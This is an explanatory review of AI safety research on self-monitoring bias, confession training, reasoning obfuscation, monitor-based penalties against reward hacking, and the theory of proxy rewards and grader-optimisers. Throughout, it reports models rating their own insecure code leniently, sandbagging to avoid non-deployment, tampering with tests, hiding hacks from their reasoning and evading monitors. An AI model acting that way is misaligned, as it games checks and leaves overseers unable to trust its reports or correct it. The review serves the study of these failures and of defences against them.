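Coding agents often review their own changes to a program. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether models are more lenient towards an action when the conversation shows that it is their own. The tests covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on tasks such as repairing software and handling email.

The researchers varied where the action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, it appeared in the user's first message of a new conversation, and the model rated it. In a second version, it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

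GPT-5's software repairs provide the clearest figures because the projects' own tests showed which repairs worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working repair higher than a randomly chosen broken one. The probability was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the repairs in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. Ignoring ties, it rated the broken repair higher in about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and 11 in 100 in the same reply. Its ratings rose more for broken repairs than for working ones, so raising the approval threshold would not fully solve the problem.

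Models could also be more lenient when judging the safety of their own actions. The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve it. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as its own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts toward higher risk ratings for a model's own action were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

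The effect was strongest for actions the model had just taken. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in the formats that presented them as Claude's own work, it separated good repairs from bad ones with a score of 0.99, so the format alone cannot explain GPT-5's leniency. Telling a model that it had written some code also made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models somehow recognise their own answers, but have not found the mechanism.

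A model that judges its own answers may also miss errors because it lacks the knowledge to notice them. That cannot be the main problem here, since GPT-5 recognised nearly all the broken repairs in a new conversation. Combining the two roles in one conversation created the failure, and developers can largely fix it by having the same model judge the action in a new conversation. This takes more computation, because a follow-up question can reuse work already done in the original conversation.

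Testing can easily miss this bias because developers often test a monitor on stored examples that people or other models produced, which would make a self-monitor look better than it is. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so they do not know how large the bias would be in long agent sessions. They also had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions on their own.

### How confessions work

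OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to answer this kind of follow-up question. After the model answers, it receives a system message requesting a confession. The model then lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession on how honest and complete it is. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the policy is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

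Suppose a policy has cheated on a coding task and earned a reward of 1 for its answer. A judge then gives 1 point to an honest admission 90% of the time and to a false denial 50% of the time. If the two rewards are separate, the policy earns an average of 1.9 by admitting that it cheated and 1.5 by denying it. If the policy also lost its answer reward when it admitted cheating, it would average only 0.9 by admitting, and training would favour denial.

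OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all answers, as OpenAI's wording implies, the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model had misbehaved in half its answers. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

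It is less clear how much training contributed to the model's honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the special training, and the team found no deliberate omissions among its errors from that stage. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough without making a dishonest model honest. That would still be useful to developers, but it provides little evidence about a model that has a reason to lie.

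### A judge that the model could fool

When a judge makes mistakes, the policy can learn to produce convincing errors, as happened in the self-judging experiments. The OpenAI team tested whether the same would happen to confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the experiment in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up to the original work.

The tasks required a specific number of words in each sentence. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The team deliberately had a weaker model, which was bad at counting, judge both the answers and the confessions.

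The policy learned to write answers that exploited the judge's weakness, so the judge caught fewer and fewer of the answers that broke the rules. The policy's confessions about those answers improved over the same period, and by the end of training it admitted to nearly 100% of its failures, even though the same weak judge scored the confessions.

Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the policy's options. On a hard coding problem, an honest attempt might pass 10% of the time and a hack 50% of the time, so the policy gets more reward by hacking. Confessing to a hack is much easier than solving the problem, and the policy can point to the evidence. A false denial might fool the judge half the time, so honesty gets more reward if the judge accepts a true confession more often than that. Confession also makes judging easier, because the judge can check one admitted fault instead of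 searching the answer for every possible fault.

The experiment supports this explanation, but it tested a favourable case, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone has pointed it out. The team also did not repeat the training without the confession reward, so some of the improvement may have had another cause, such as the policy becoming better at detecting its own failures.

### What confessions leave out

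The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When a model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to name the bad behaviour and connect it to an instruction it had broken. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because even before training it rarely confessed to things it had not done.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly. After training, its confessions did worse on this test. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it was trying to avoid exceeding the threshold.

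These were borderline cases, but the missing reason matters because a developer who learns only that the answers were wrong could conclude that the model lacks the ability. A model's reason for doing something is also harder to verify than the action itself. Researchers could check the reason by running the same questions without the deployment threshold and seeing whether the score changes.

Critics of the method doubt that honesty will remain the easiest course in harder cases. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model explains the tampering, the judge misunderstands and rejects the confession 5% of the time. Staying silent then earns the reward 99.9% of the time, while confessing earns it only 95%. The model could fill its confession with minor faults and leave out the serious one.

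The OpenAI team is exploring a heavy penalty for omissions, which could make honesty the better choice again, and giving the judge more computation. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a detected omission loses L, silence earns 0.999 − 0.001 × L on average. Honesty earns 0.95, so it is the better choice only if L is greater than 49. The penalty has to be larger when detection is rarer, and any judge that wrongly detects omissions will punish honest models heavily.

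The fixed format of confessions is another limitation. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may honestly answer the questions developers ask but not reveal problems they did not think to ask about. The chain of thought can reveal such problems, so the researchers consider confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, monitors that read confessions often did worse than those that read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases.

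Confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, which gives them a clear advantage over reading the chain of thought. They might therefore remain useful for models that reason in hidden states. However, they report misbehaviour after it has happened rather than preventing it.

### Separate rewards or separate networks?

The same network writes both the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because the model can draw on the internal activity that led to its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. An outside monitor has to infer that reasoning from what it can observe. But Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient when they rate their own recent actions, as they do in a confession.

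Training for honesty may overcome that leniency, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Barak and colleagues left open whether a model confesses more accurately about its own work. A test could compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers, before and after training. It would have to use misbehaviour that the model actually produces, which makes it hard to test severe misbehaviour that developers hope never to see.

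*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles more strictly by putting an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's behaviour. Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in theory make the answers worse.

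Other attempts to give honesty its own place in a model's output have had less success. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to be honest in ordinary conversation, which raised its average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five tests. They also tried training it to be honest in a marked part of its response, but none of these versions did better than training the model for general honesty and then asking it to answer honestly in the marked part.

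Separate rewards probably matter more than separate networks for honest reporting. Even a separate reporter would learn to deny misconduct if admissions lowered its reward. A separate network mainly protects the rest of the model from side effects of the training. The weak-judge experiment fits this view, since confessions became more accurate without a separate reporting network or a better judge. But the experiment did not test such a network, so it cannot show which kind of separation matters more.

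### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can also make a monitor part of the model, even if the monitor remains a separate program. In the small experimental run that Google described, for example, the penalty on the written reasoning gave the policy an incentive to stop writing about hacks.

The table shows what the figures Cheng quotes would mean for a monitor, starting with 100 hacks and assuming that the 26% rise in suspicious solution features means 26% more hacks.

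| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted hacks mentioned in the reasoning would record a fall of about 10%, although hacks had risen by about a quarter. Counting hacking-related words, which fell by 61%, would be even more misleading.

The hacks stayed in the solutions, so the failure had not moved, and the reward still favoured hacking. Only the evidence in the reasoning declined, which made the hacking harder to see. Google could detect this because it also measured features of the solutions, which did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

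Google's comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. But the comparison Cheng quotes covers only the wording, so the rise in suspicious features may be due to ordinary reward hacking that would have increased even without the penalty.

The size of the effect may also depend on how well a model can control its written reasoning. A model with less control might respond more slowly to the same penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any current model. Developers did not know this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark that measures this control did not exist yet.

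### Grading the reasoning by accident

OpenAI discovered that it had sometimes shown models' reasoning to the graders that scored their answers during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's conclusion that this probably did little damage. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

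OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well monitors could detect behaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

The result differs from Google's, but the training pressure was also different. Google directly penalized reasoning about hacks, whereas OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning, but it seems to have had little effect on their scores. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of the training episodes.

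Redwood Research largely agrees with OpenAI but points out that both measurements could have missed a rare effect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader gave those episodes a lower score. That would be 15 episodes in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning this wish without any change in the general measure.

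Such an effect might not stop a monitor from noticing when the model planned a harmful action, but it could remove early evidence that the model had goals its developers did not intend. According to the review, it is plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the training suppressed such evidence. The review also argues that a much larger part of training could have the same effect, because pressure on a model's answers can change its reasoning too.

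### Pressure on answers can change the reasoning

Many developers try to keep reasoning informative by never grading it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They penalised certain content in models' answers, left the reasoning ungraded, and checked whether a monitor could still find the penalised behaviour in the reasoning.

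They trace the effect to the way reinforcement learning updates a model. If T is the reward for the task and P is the penalty on the answer, a simplified update is

change in weights ∝ (T + P) ∇ log π(reasoning) + (T + P) ∇ log π(answer)

Here ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make a piece of text more likely. The penalty depends only on the answer, but it appears in both terms, so it also affects the reasoning.

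Rewarding a model's answers changes its reasoning in two ways. The model writes its answer after its reasoning, so reasoning that avoids a subject tends to lead to answers that avoid it too. These answers earn more reward, so the first term makes that kind of reasoning more likely. The second term changes the weights that produce both the answer and the reasoning, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may also start to write harmless-looking reasoning.

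Each route has its own remedy. Removing P from the first term leaves the reasoning rewarded only for helping with the task. If one model writes the reasoning and another writes the answer, changes to the answering model cannot spread to the reasoning through shared weights.

The team tested these remedies in three settings, averaging the results over ten runs. In one setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle whose answer it could reliably find only by reading the program that checked its submission. After training with a penalty on its output, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but a monitor found fewer signs in its reasoning that the model had read the program. Using both remedies together eliminated this effect without lowering the reward much.

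In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it needed a hint to get them right. A penalty for mentioning the hint in the answer also made the model mention it much less in its reasoning, although the model still used the hint. Either remedy alone kept the reasoning useful for monitoring but reduced the training reward. With both remedies, the reasoning was about as easy to monitor as without the penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero.

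In the third setting, the model factored mathematical expressions and was penalized for writing an intermediate expression in its answer. The expression disappeared from its reasoning as well, which shows that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons. The model was not necessarily hiding the step, since it may have stopped using it. With both remedies, the expression returned in most cases and the reward stayed the same.

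Separating the reasoning from the answer can therefore preserve useful evidence, but sometimes with serious drawbacks. The results also apply mainly to information that a model can leave out and still do the task. Earlier studies found that reasoning tends to remain informative when the model needs to write it down to succeed.

### Training against a separate monitor

Developers may accept some loss of visibility if a monitor's penalties stop the bad behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests whether such penalties work. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three environments where it could earn reward by tampering with coding tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or adding false facts to a biography. The model wrote no reasoning, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times.

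In the coding environment, they first tried simple penalties from two monitors, a probe of the policy's internal activity and a much larger language model that read its answers. In most runs, the policy still ended up hacking. Its ability to solve problems improved only slightly over training with the language model as monitor and got slightly worse with the probe, while a policy trained without the loophole improved far more.

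The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even though the real monitors were no less accurate before training. As with fixed checks and majority votes, random errors did less harm than errors that followed a pattern.

With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, hacking earned an average reward of about 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. An imperfect monitor can therefore work, as long as its errors remain random. Real monitors' errors usually have some pattern, so their accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well they will work during training.

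Wong and colleagues got better results when they improved the design. They trained a probe on examples of the hack from three earlier runs, and it prevented the hack entirely when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in new ones. Adding easier problems to the training data reduced hacking with or without a monitor, probably because honest attempts then earned more reward. In the medical and biography environments, better monitor designs reduced hacking, in some cases to the level before training.

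Monitors that intervened often or imposed large penalties were better at suppressing hacking, but policies also learned to evade them more often. Even the probe trained on earlier hacks showed signs of being evaded in new runs, although hacking stayed low. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of training against probes that detect deception, also found that models can learn to evade detection, but that a large enough penalty combined with strong enough KL regularisation can produce honest models.

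Once a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, fewer warnings no longer show that behaviour has improved. Wong and colleagues could tell whether it had because they had built the loopholes and knew which answers exploited them. Developers who do not know every loophole need a second check that is not used in training, such as people reading a random sample of answers. If developers use the results to adjust the reward or choose which model to keep, this check will gradually lose its independence too.

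## Does theory say that the error must survive somewhere?

Policies have learned to exploit reward models, fixed checks, language model judges and monitors. These cases might suggest a general rule that any stand-in for what people want contains errors, and that removing a component only moves those errors elsewhere. Two pieces of theory from 2022 bear on that rule. One is a theorem about when a policy can safely optimise a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. The other is a dispute about AI systems whose own goal is to get good evaluations.

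### When can a policy safely optimise a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of policies. Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

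Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The definition leaves out how training gets from one policy to another, because researchers understand that process poorly.

The paper's example is a household robot that earns points for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each policy is a fixed set of rooms to clean, so the robot has eight possible policies, from cleaning none to cleaning all three.

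| True points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy points | Hackable? | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic over the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone |

A proxy can therefore leave things out and still be safe. As a rough guide, the things it leaves out must together matter no more than any single thing it includes. A small change in the true values can break this condition, as the last two rows show.

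### Why random choices change the answer

The proxy in the top row stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans all three rooms with probability λ and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 2λ proxy points and 3λ true points. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 proxy points and 1 true point.

The proxy gives the random robot a higher score than the other robot whenever λ is above zero, but the true reward does so only when λ is above one third. Between those values, the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. At λ = 1/6, for example, the random robot leaves the whole house dirty five times out of six. It scores 0.33 on the proxy against the other robot's 0, but 0.5 on the true reward against the other robot's 1.

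Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the set contains every policy that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation, then an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards values every policy equally. A proxy that values every policy equally is unhackable because it never favours one over another, which also makes it useless for training.

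The reason is that average reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over situations s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

A policy's expected return is the sum of R × F over all situations and actions, where R is the reward for taking an action in a situation and F is how often the policy does so, with later actions counting for less. For each reward function, return therefore rises fastest in the same direction everywhere in the space of possible F values. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, a policy that can adjust all its probabilities can make some small change that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

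Restricting the policies helps only if it removes these small steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, and neither does considering only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still have room for a small step in every direction. The same should be true of policies within a given KL divergence of a reference model. A KL limit can reduce how much true reward a policy loses, but it does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

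If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, then every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and the one developers have may still be hackable. For example, the proxy that rewarded only the attic failed even though the robot had just eight policies.

The guarantee can be easy to achieve but weak if it covers very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its learned reward is not hackable on a set of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the learned reward. The best policy therefore cannot score higher than the reference policy on the learned reward but lower on the true reward. The result does not cover the policies that training passes through before it reaches the best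 one.

### What the theorem leaves open

A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to wash dishes. In principle, some behaviour would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, earning a low proxy reward and a very high true one. This makes the dishwashing reward hackable, although no robot would discover the behaviour while learning to wash dishes. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable however small the loss in true reward.

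*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one. If a policy does badly after training on an unrelated reward, the reward was the wrong one, and calling the result hacking adds little.

The theorem supports one part of the general rule, that replacing one imperfect reward with another cannot provide a complete guarantee against hacking. The implicit reward in DPO, a pass or fail check and a judge's score are all proxies, so each is hackable in this strict sense unless it ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation or use methods that do not maximise a reward, such as imitation learning. Such methods can fail in other ways. For example, the driving network trained by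 imitation learned to brake when a dashboard light came on.

But the theorem compares a proxy with a true reward, not one training pipeline with another, so it does not imply that a new proxy has the old proxy's error, that its errors are equally large, or that training will find them. In the example with three responses, the error did move from the reward model to the policy, but that was because no comparison covered the third response.

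The cleaning robot provides a counterexample to the idea that failures are conserved. Suppose each cleaned room is worth one point, and the proxy adds the scores of two components. A checklist gives one point each for the attic and bedroom, and a faulty camera gives two more for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic (3 points) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 point), although cleaning the attic is worth less. If developers remove the camera, the checklist alone is unhackable over the eight fixed policies. The ranking error disappears rather than moving to the checklist, because it came only from the camera's score.

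### An agent that wants a good grade

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in several 2022 essays that some failures exist only because of how people imagine an AI's goals. Turner criticised a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan will produce. Turner calls the actor a grader-optimiser if its main goal is to get the highest possible evaluation.

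Such an agent cares about predictions of diamonds, and values diamonds only as a way to get those predictions. If some plan would fool the grader into predicting more diamonds than any real factory could make, the agent wants that plan. The grader does not need to exist as a physical object. An agent searching for the plan that a particular person would rate most highly after thinking about it for a while would still be looking for plans that the person would overrate.

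Turner explains the difference by comparing two possible children of a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. Evaluation-child cares about doing what his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, while value-child cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two children act alike. Then evaluation-child learns more about his mother and notices, for example, that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that writing a strange sequence of symbols on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child would have no reason to write the symbols, because he cares about working hard and writing them isn't hard work.

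Turner's argument relies on the optimiser's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, the best of 1,000 by about 3.2, and the best of a million by about 4.9. With errors like these, the overrating grows only slowly as the search widens. The danger is much greater if the grader vastly overrates a few plans, because a wide enough search will find them and rank them at the top.

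Turner thinks that such plans will exist for any realistic grader. In the 2022 essays, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor. Turner proposes dropping the grader from the agent's goals, and argues that an agent that wants diamonds also wants to avoid mistakes about diamonds, because those mistakes would leave it with fewer.

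### Does the error come back as a wrong value?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an agent might trick its evaluator but disagreed that instilling values directly avoids the underlying problem. The mother still has to produce value-child, and that process can go wrong. She might get "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

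The same can happen with diamonds. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for a plan that produced them, the agent could come to value pictures. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later fill the universe with quartz. Shah thinks intelligent agents select their plans strongly, so the outcome is bad if they select for the wrong thing. The risk is that an agent tricks its evaluator under one design or has the wrong values under the other. Turner had described only the first risk, so the essays could not show which design was safer.

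Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that Turner's comparison left out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an agent that values what it understands as diamonds. If the agent's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may fill the world with something the programmer does not consider a diamond. The programmer would see this as exploiting an edge case, while the agent would see it as a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes concluded that the conflict was still there but had moved "off-stage".

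Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect. One student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both care about school and will probably do well. Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, so removing or weakening a few of them usually leaves the value in place. A grader-optimiser, by contrast, searches for the plan its grader will rate highest, so one badly overrated plan may be enough to make it fail.

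Turner also answered that values guide the search for plans and are not what the search is for. An agent that values diamonds looks for ways to make diamonds, not for thoughts that would strongly activate its diamond value. It can also reflect on its own thinking, so if it predicts that considering a plan would trick it into overestimating how many diamonds the plan would produce, it has a reason to avoid considering it.

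Value-child can still make mistakes. Another participant in the discussion, tailcalled, suggested that value-child might read popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that value-child could make such a mistake but replied that value-child would not be looking for it.

Shah and Byrnes doubted that only values can tolerate error. Shah pointed out that a grader can also be imperfect if the agent can't exploit its errors. Byrnes imagined a grader that compares each plan with a billion graded patterns and would still work if a few were missing.

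Turner's examples also concern errors that leave the target roughly the same. The two students differ in how much they care about grades, and pink diamonds are still diamonds. Shah's quartz example changes the target, and an agent that pursues quartz competently will not correct the mistake. So imperfect values can avoid disaster only if the imperfection stays within what people would accept. Turner acknowledged that small changes in the strength of an agent's values could sometimes change its behaviour abruptly, and called this a key source of danger.

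Another commenter doubted that values would keep steering the search without becoming its target. A reflective agent may study its many learned influences, work out what they seem to be for, and make that its explicit goal. For example, a kind person with ordinary rules against harming people might summarise those rules as a theory of the greatest good and then do something extreme in its name. If advanced agents do this, they could optimise a flawed summary of their own values, much as a grader-optimiser exploits a flawed grader.

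### How an agent thinks and how developers trained it

Charles Foster, who also took part in the discussion, separated two questions that the dispute had mixed together: how the agent should make decisions, and how developers get it to make them that way. Turner's argument about graders applies only to the first question, so it does not rule out using a grader in training.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the agent may never form a goal about the reward itself. For instance, a simulated robot trained with human ratings to do a backflip may learn to do the backflip rather than to get a high rating. Turner proposes to "cut out the middleman" by training the wanted motives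 into the agent directly.

The distinction matters when developers remove a training component. RLHF does not necessarily give a policy the goal of scoring well on the reward model, and switching to DPO does not by itself determine the policy's goals. Turner proposes removing a motive from an agent, so developers could follow the proposal while keeping their reward model.

Training can also produce behaviour that exploits a grader without any such motive. The self-judging models that learned to write more convincing errors didn't have to want to deceive their judge, because training favoured whatever the judge accepted. This supports Shah's point that training can pass a grader's mistakes on to a model, but it doesn't refute Turner's claim that an agent that wants high grades would also search for mistakes that training had never rewarded.

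The same essay argues that a perfect measure of values cannot be necessary for acquiring them, because people acquired theirs without one. The human example is good evidence that minds can care about things other than evaluations, but weaker evidence that developers can choose a model's values, since parents and schools have only limited control over what a child will care about.

Turner also points out that nobody has found an objective that a very capable agent could safely maximise, even for apparently simple tasks such as making diamonds or copying a strawberry. If human values were the main difficulty, these tasks should be easier, so Turner blames the use of a grader as the goal. Another explanation is that any real-world task is hard to specify, in which case developers would have trouble instilling even simple values.

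Some of the disagreement turned out to be about words. After talking with Byrnes, Turner clarified in December 2022 that not every optimisation process that includes a grader counts as "grader optimisation". Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader-optimiser, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just using a grader.

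Byrnes drew a similar distinction in another comment. People do what feels like a good idea, so in a sense their decisions always go through an internal grader, which is almost true by definition. Having that feeling as a goal, as a hedonist might, is different. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this account. It narrows the claim, because removing the grader from an agent's goals leaves a grader in its decision process, and that grader can still be wrong.

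### Which failures would disappear?

A made-up example can show which failures Turner's change removes and which it does not. An agent has to choose one of three plans, and its expectations may be wrong.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Diamonds the agent expects | Grade the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better diamond press | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Send the grader a forged report | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
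| Make cheap crystals that the agent mistakes for diamonds | 0 | 500 | 0 |

An agent that wants a high grade forges the report even though it knows that the plan produces no diamonds, so teaching it more about diamonds would not help. An agent that wants diamonds rejects the forged report because it expects the plan to produce none. This failure disappears because it depended on the agent wanting the grade more than the diamonds.

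However, the agent that wants diamonds then makes the cheap crystals. The grade-seeking agent would have avoided this mistake because it knows that the grader rejects the crystals. If developers correct the first agent's concept of a diamond, that agent will choose the press. If they merely assume that its concept is correct, they have only relabeled the grader's error as an error in the agent's values.

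Considering fewer plans doesn't solve this by itself. Turner imagines an agent that thinks of a handful of plans, as people do, instead of ranking every possible one. Such an agent is less likely to find a plan that completely fools the grader. But Shah replies that in a capable agent, the process that generates those few plans will already have selected them strongly. If the agent learned how to generate plans from training that rewarded cheap crystals, all its plans may involve cheap crystals.

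Foster made the strongest case for dropping the grader from the goal. Developers have to instil the right motive in an agent that values diamonds. If the agent values evaluations instead, they have to instil the motive to seek good evaluations and also build a grader that the agent cannot exploit, which seems to require strictly more.

Shah answered that both requirements come from the difficulty of accurately evaluating what a model does. If developers cannot tell real diamonds from a picture held in front of the camera, they will reward the picture and instil the wrong value. Developers who can accurately evaluate the model's plans already have a good grader. Accurate evaluation may require seeing all the reasoning that led to a plan. For example, developers who see only a finished plan to synthesise a DNA sequence and release it in a pond learn little about what the sequence is for.

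Shah acknowledged a gap in this argument. An 80% complete solution might be enough to instill good values, while a grader that an agent is trying to exploit might need one that is more than 99% complete. Turner relies on that difference. To shape an agent's values, developers need to reward it correctly in the situations that occur in training, at least until it can protect its own values, whereas controlling a grader-optimiser requires a grader that is right about every plan the agent might think of.

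Suppose a grader wrongly approves one plan in a million. If training grades 100,000 plans chosen at random, there is about a 90% chance of no such errors. An agent that later searches a billion plans for the highest grade has about a thousand errors to choose from. In this case, taking the grader out of the agent's goals removes nearly all the danger.

But training moves a policy towards whatever earns reward, so the plans in training are not chosen at random. For example, the policy that ended up writing little except "Thought Process:" learned to exploit its judge's weakness during training. The more strongly training optimises against a grader, the more instilling values requires a grader that can resist attack. Turner's advantage is therefore largest when training is light and the agent later becomes much more capable, and smallest when the policy has already exploited the grader during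 training.

It was also unclear what counts as a grader-optimiser. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts one if it expects the new plan to produce more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like a grader-optimiser, because it keeps looking for plans with higher scores. Turner replied that the score only guides the search, and that an agent trained to please a grader would come up with different plans, such as studying how the grader works. But Turner admitted to having no satisfactory general definition of the distinction.

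Shah accepted that the two agents might make different plans. But if the difference comes from what training rewarded, a comparison of their safety has to include their training, which Turner had set aside.

Foster and Shah eventually agreed that neither design was obviously more promising. Foster still leaned towards agents with direct values, arguing that if developers could read an agent's thoughts well enough to catch it exploiting a grader, they could use the same ability to give it better motives instead of relying on a permanent restraint it did not want to keep. Shah, if forced to choose, leaned towards grader-optimisers, because people do not know exactly which values they want an AI to have and so may prefer one that follows a process they trust, such as helping them work out what they want.
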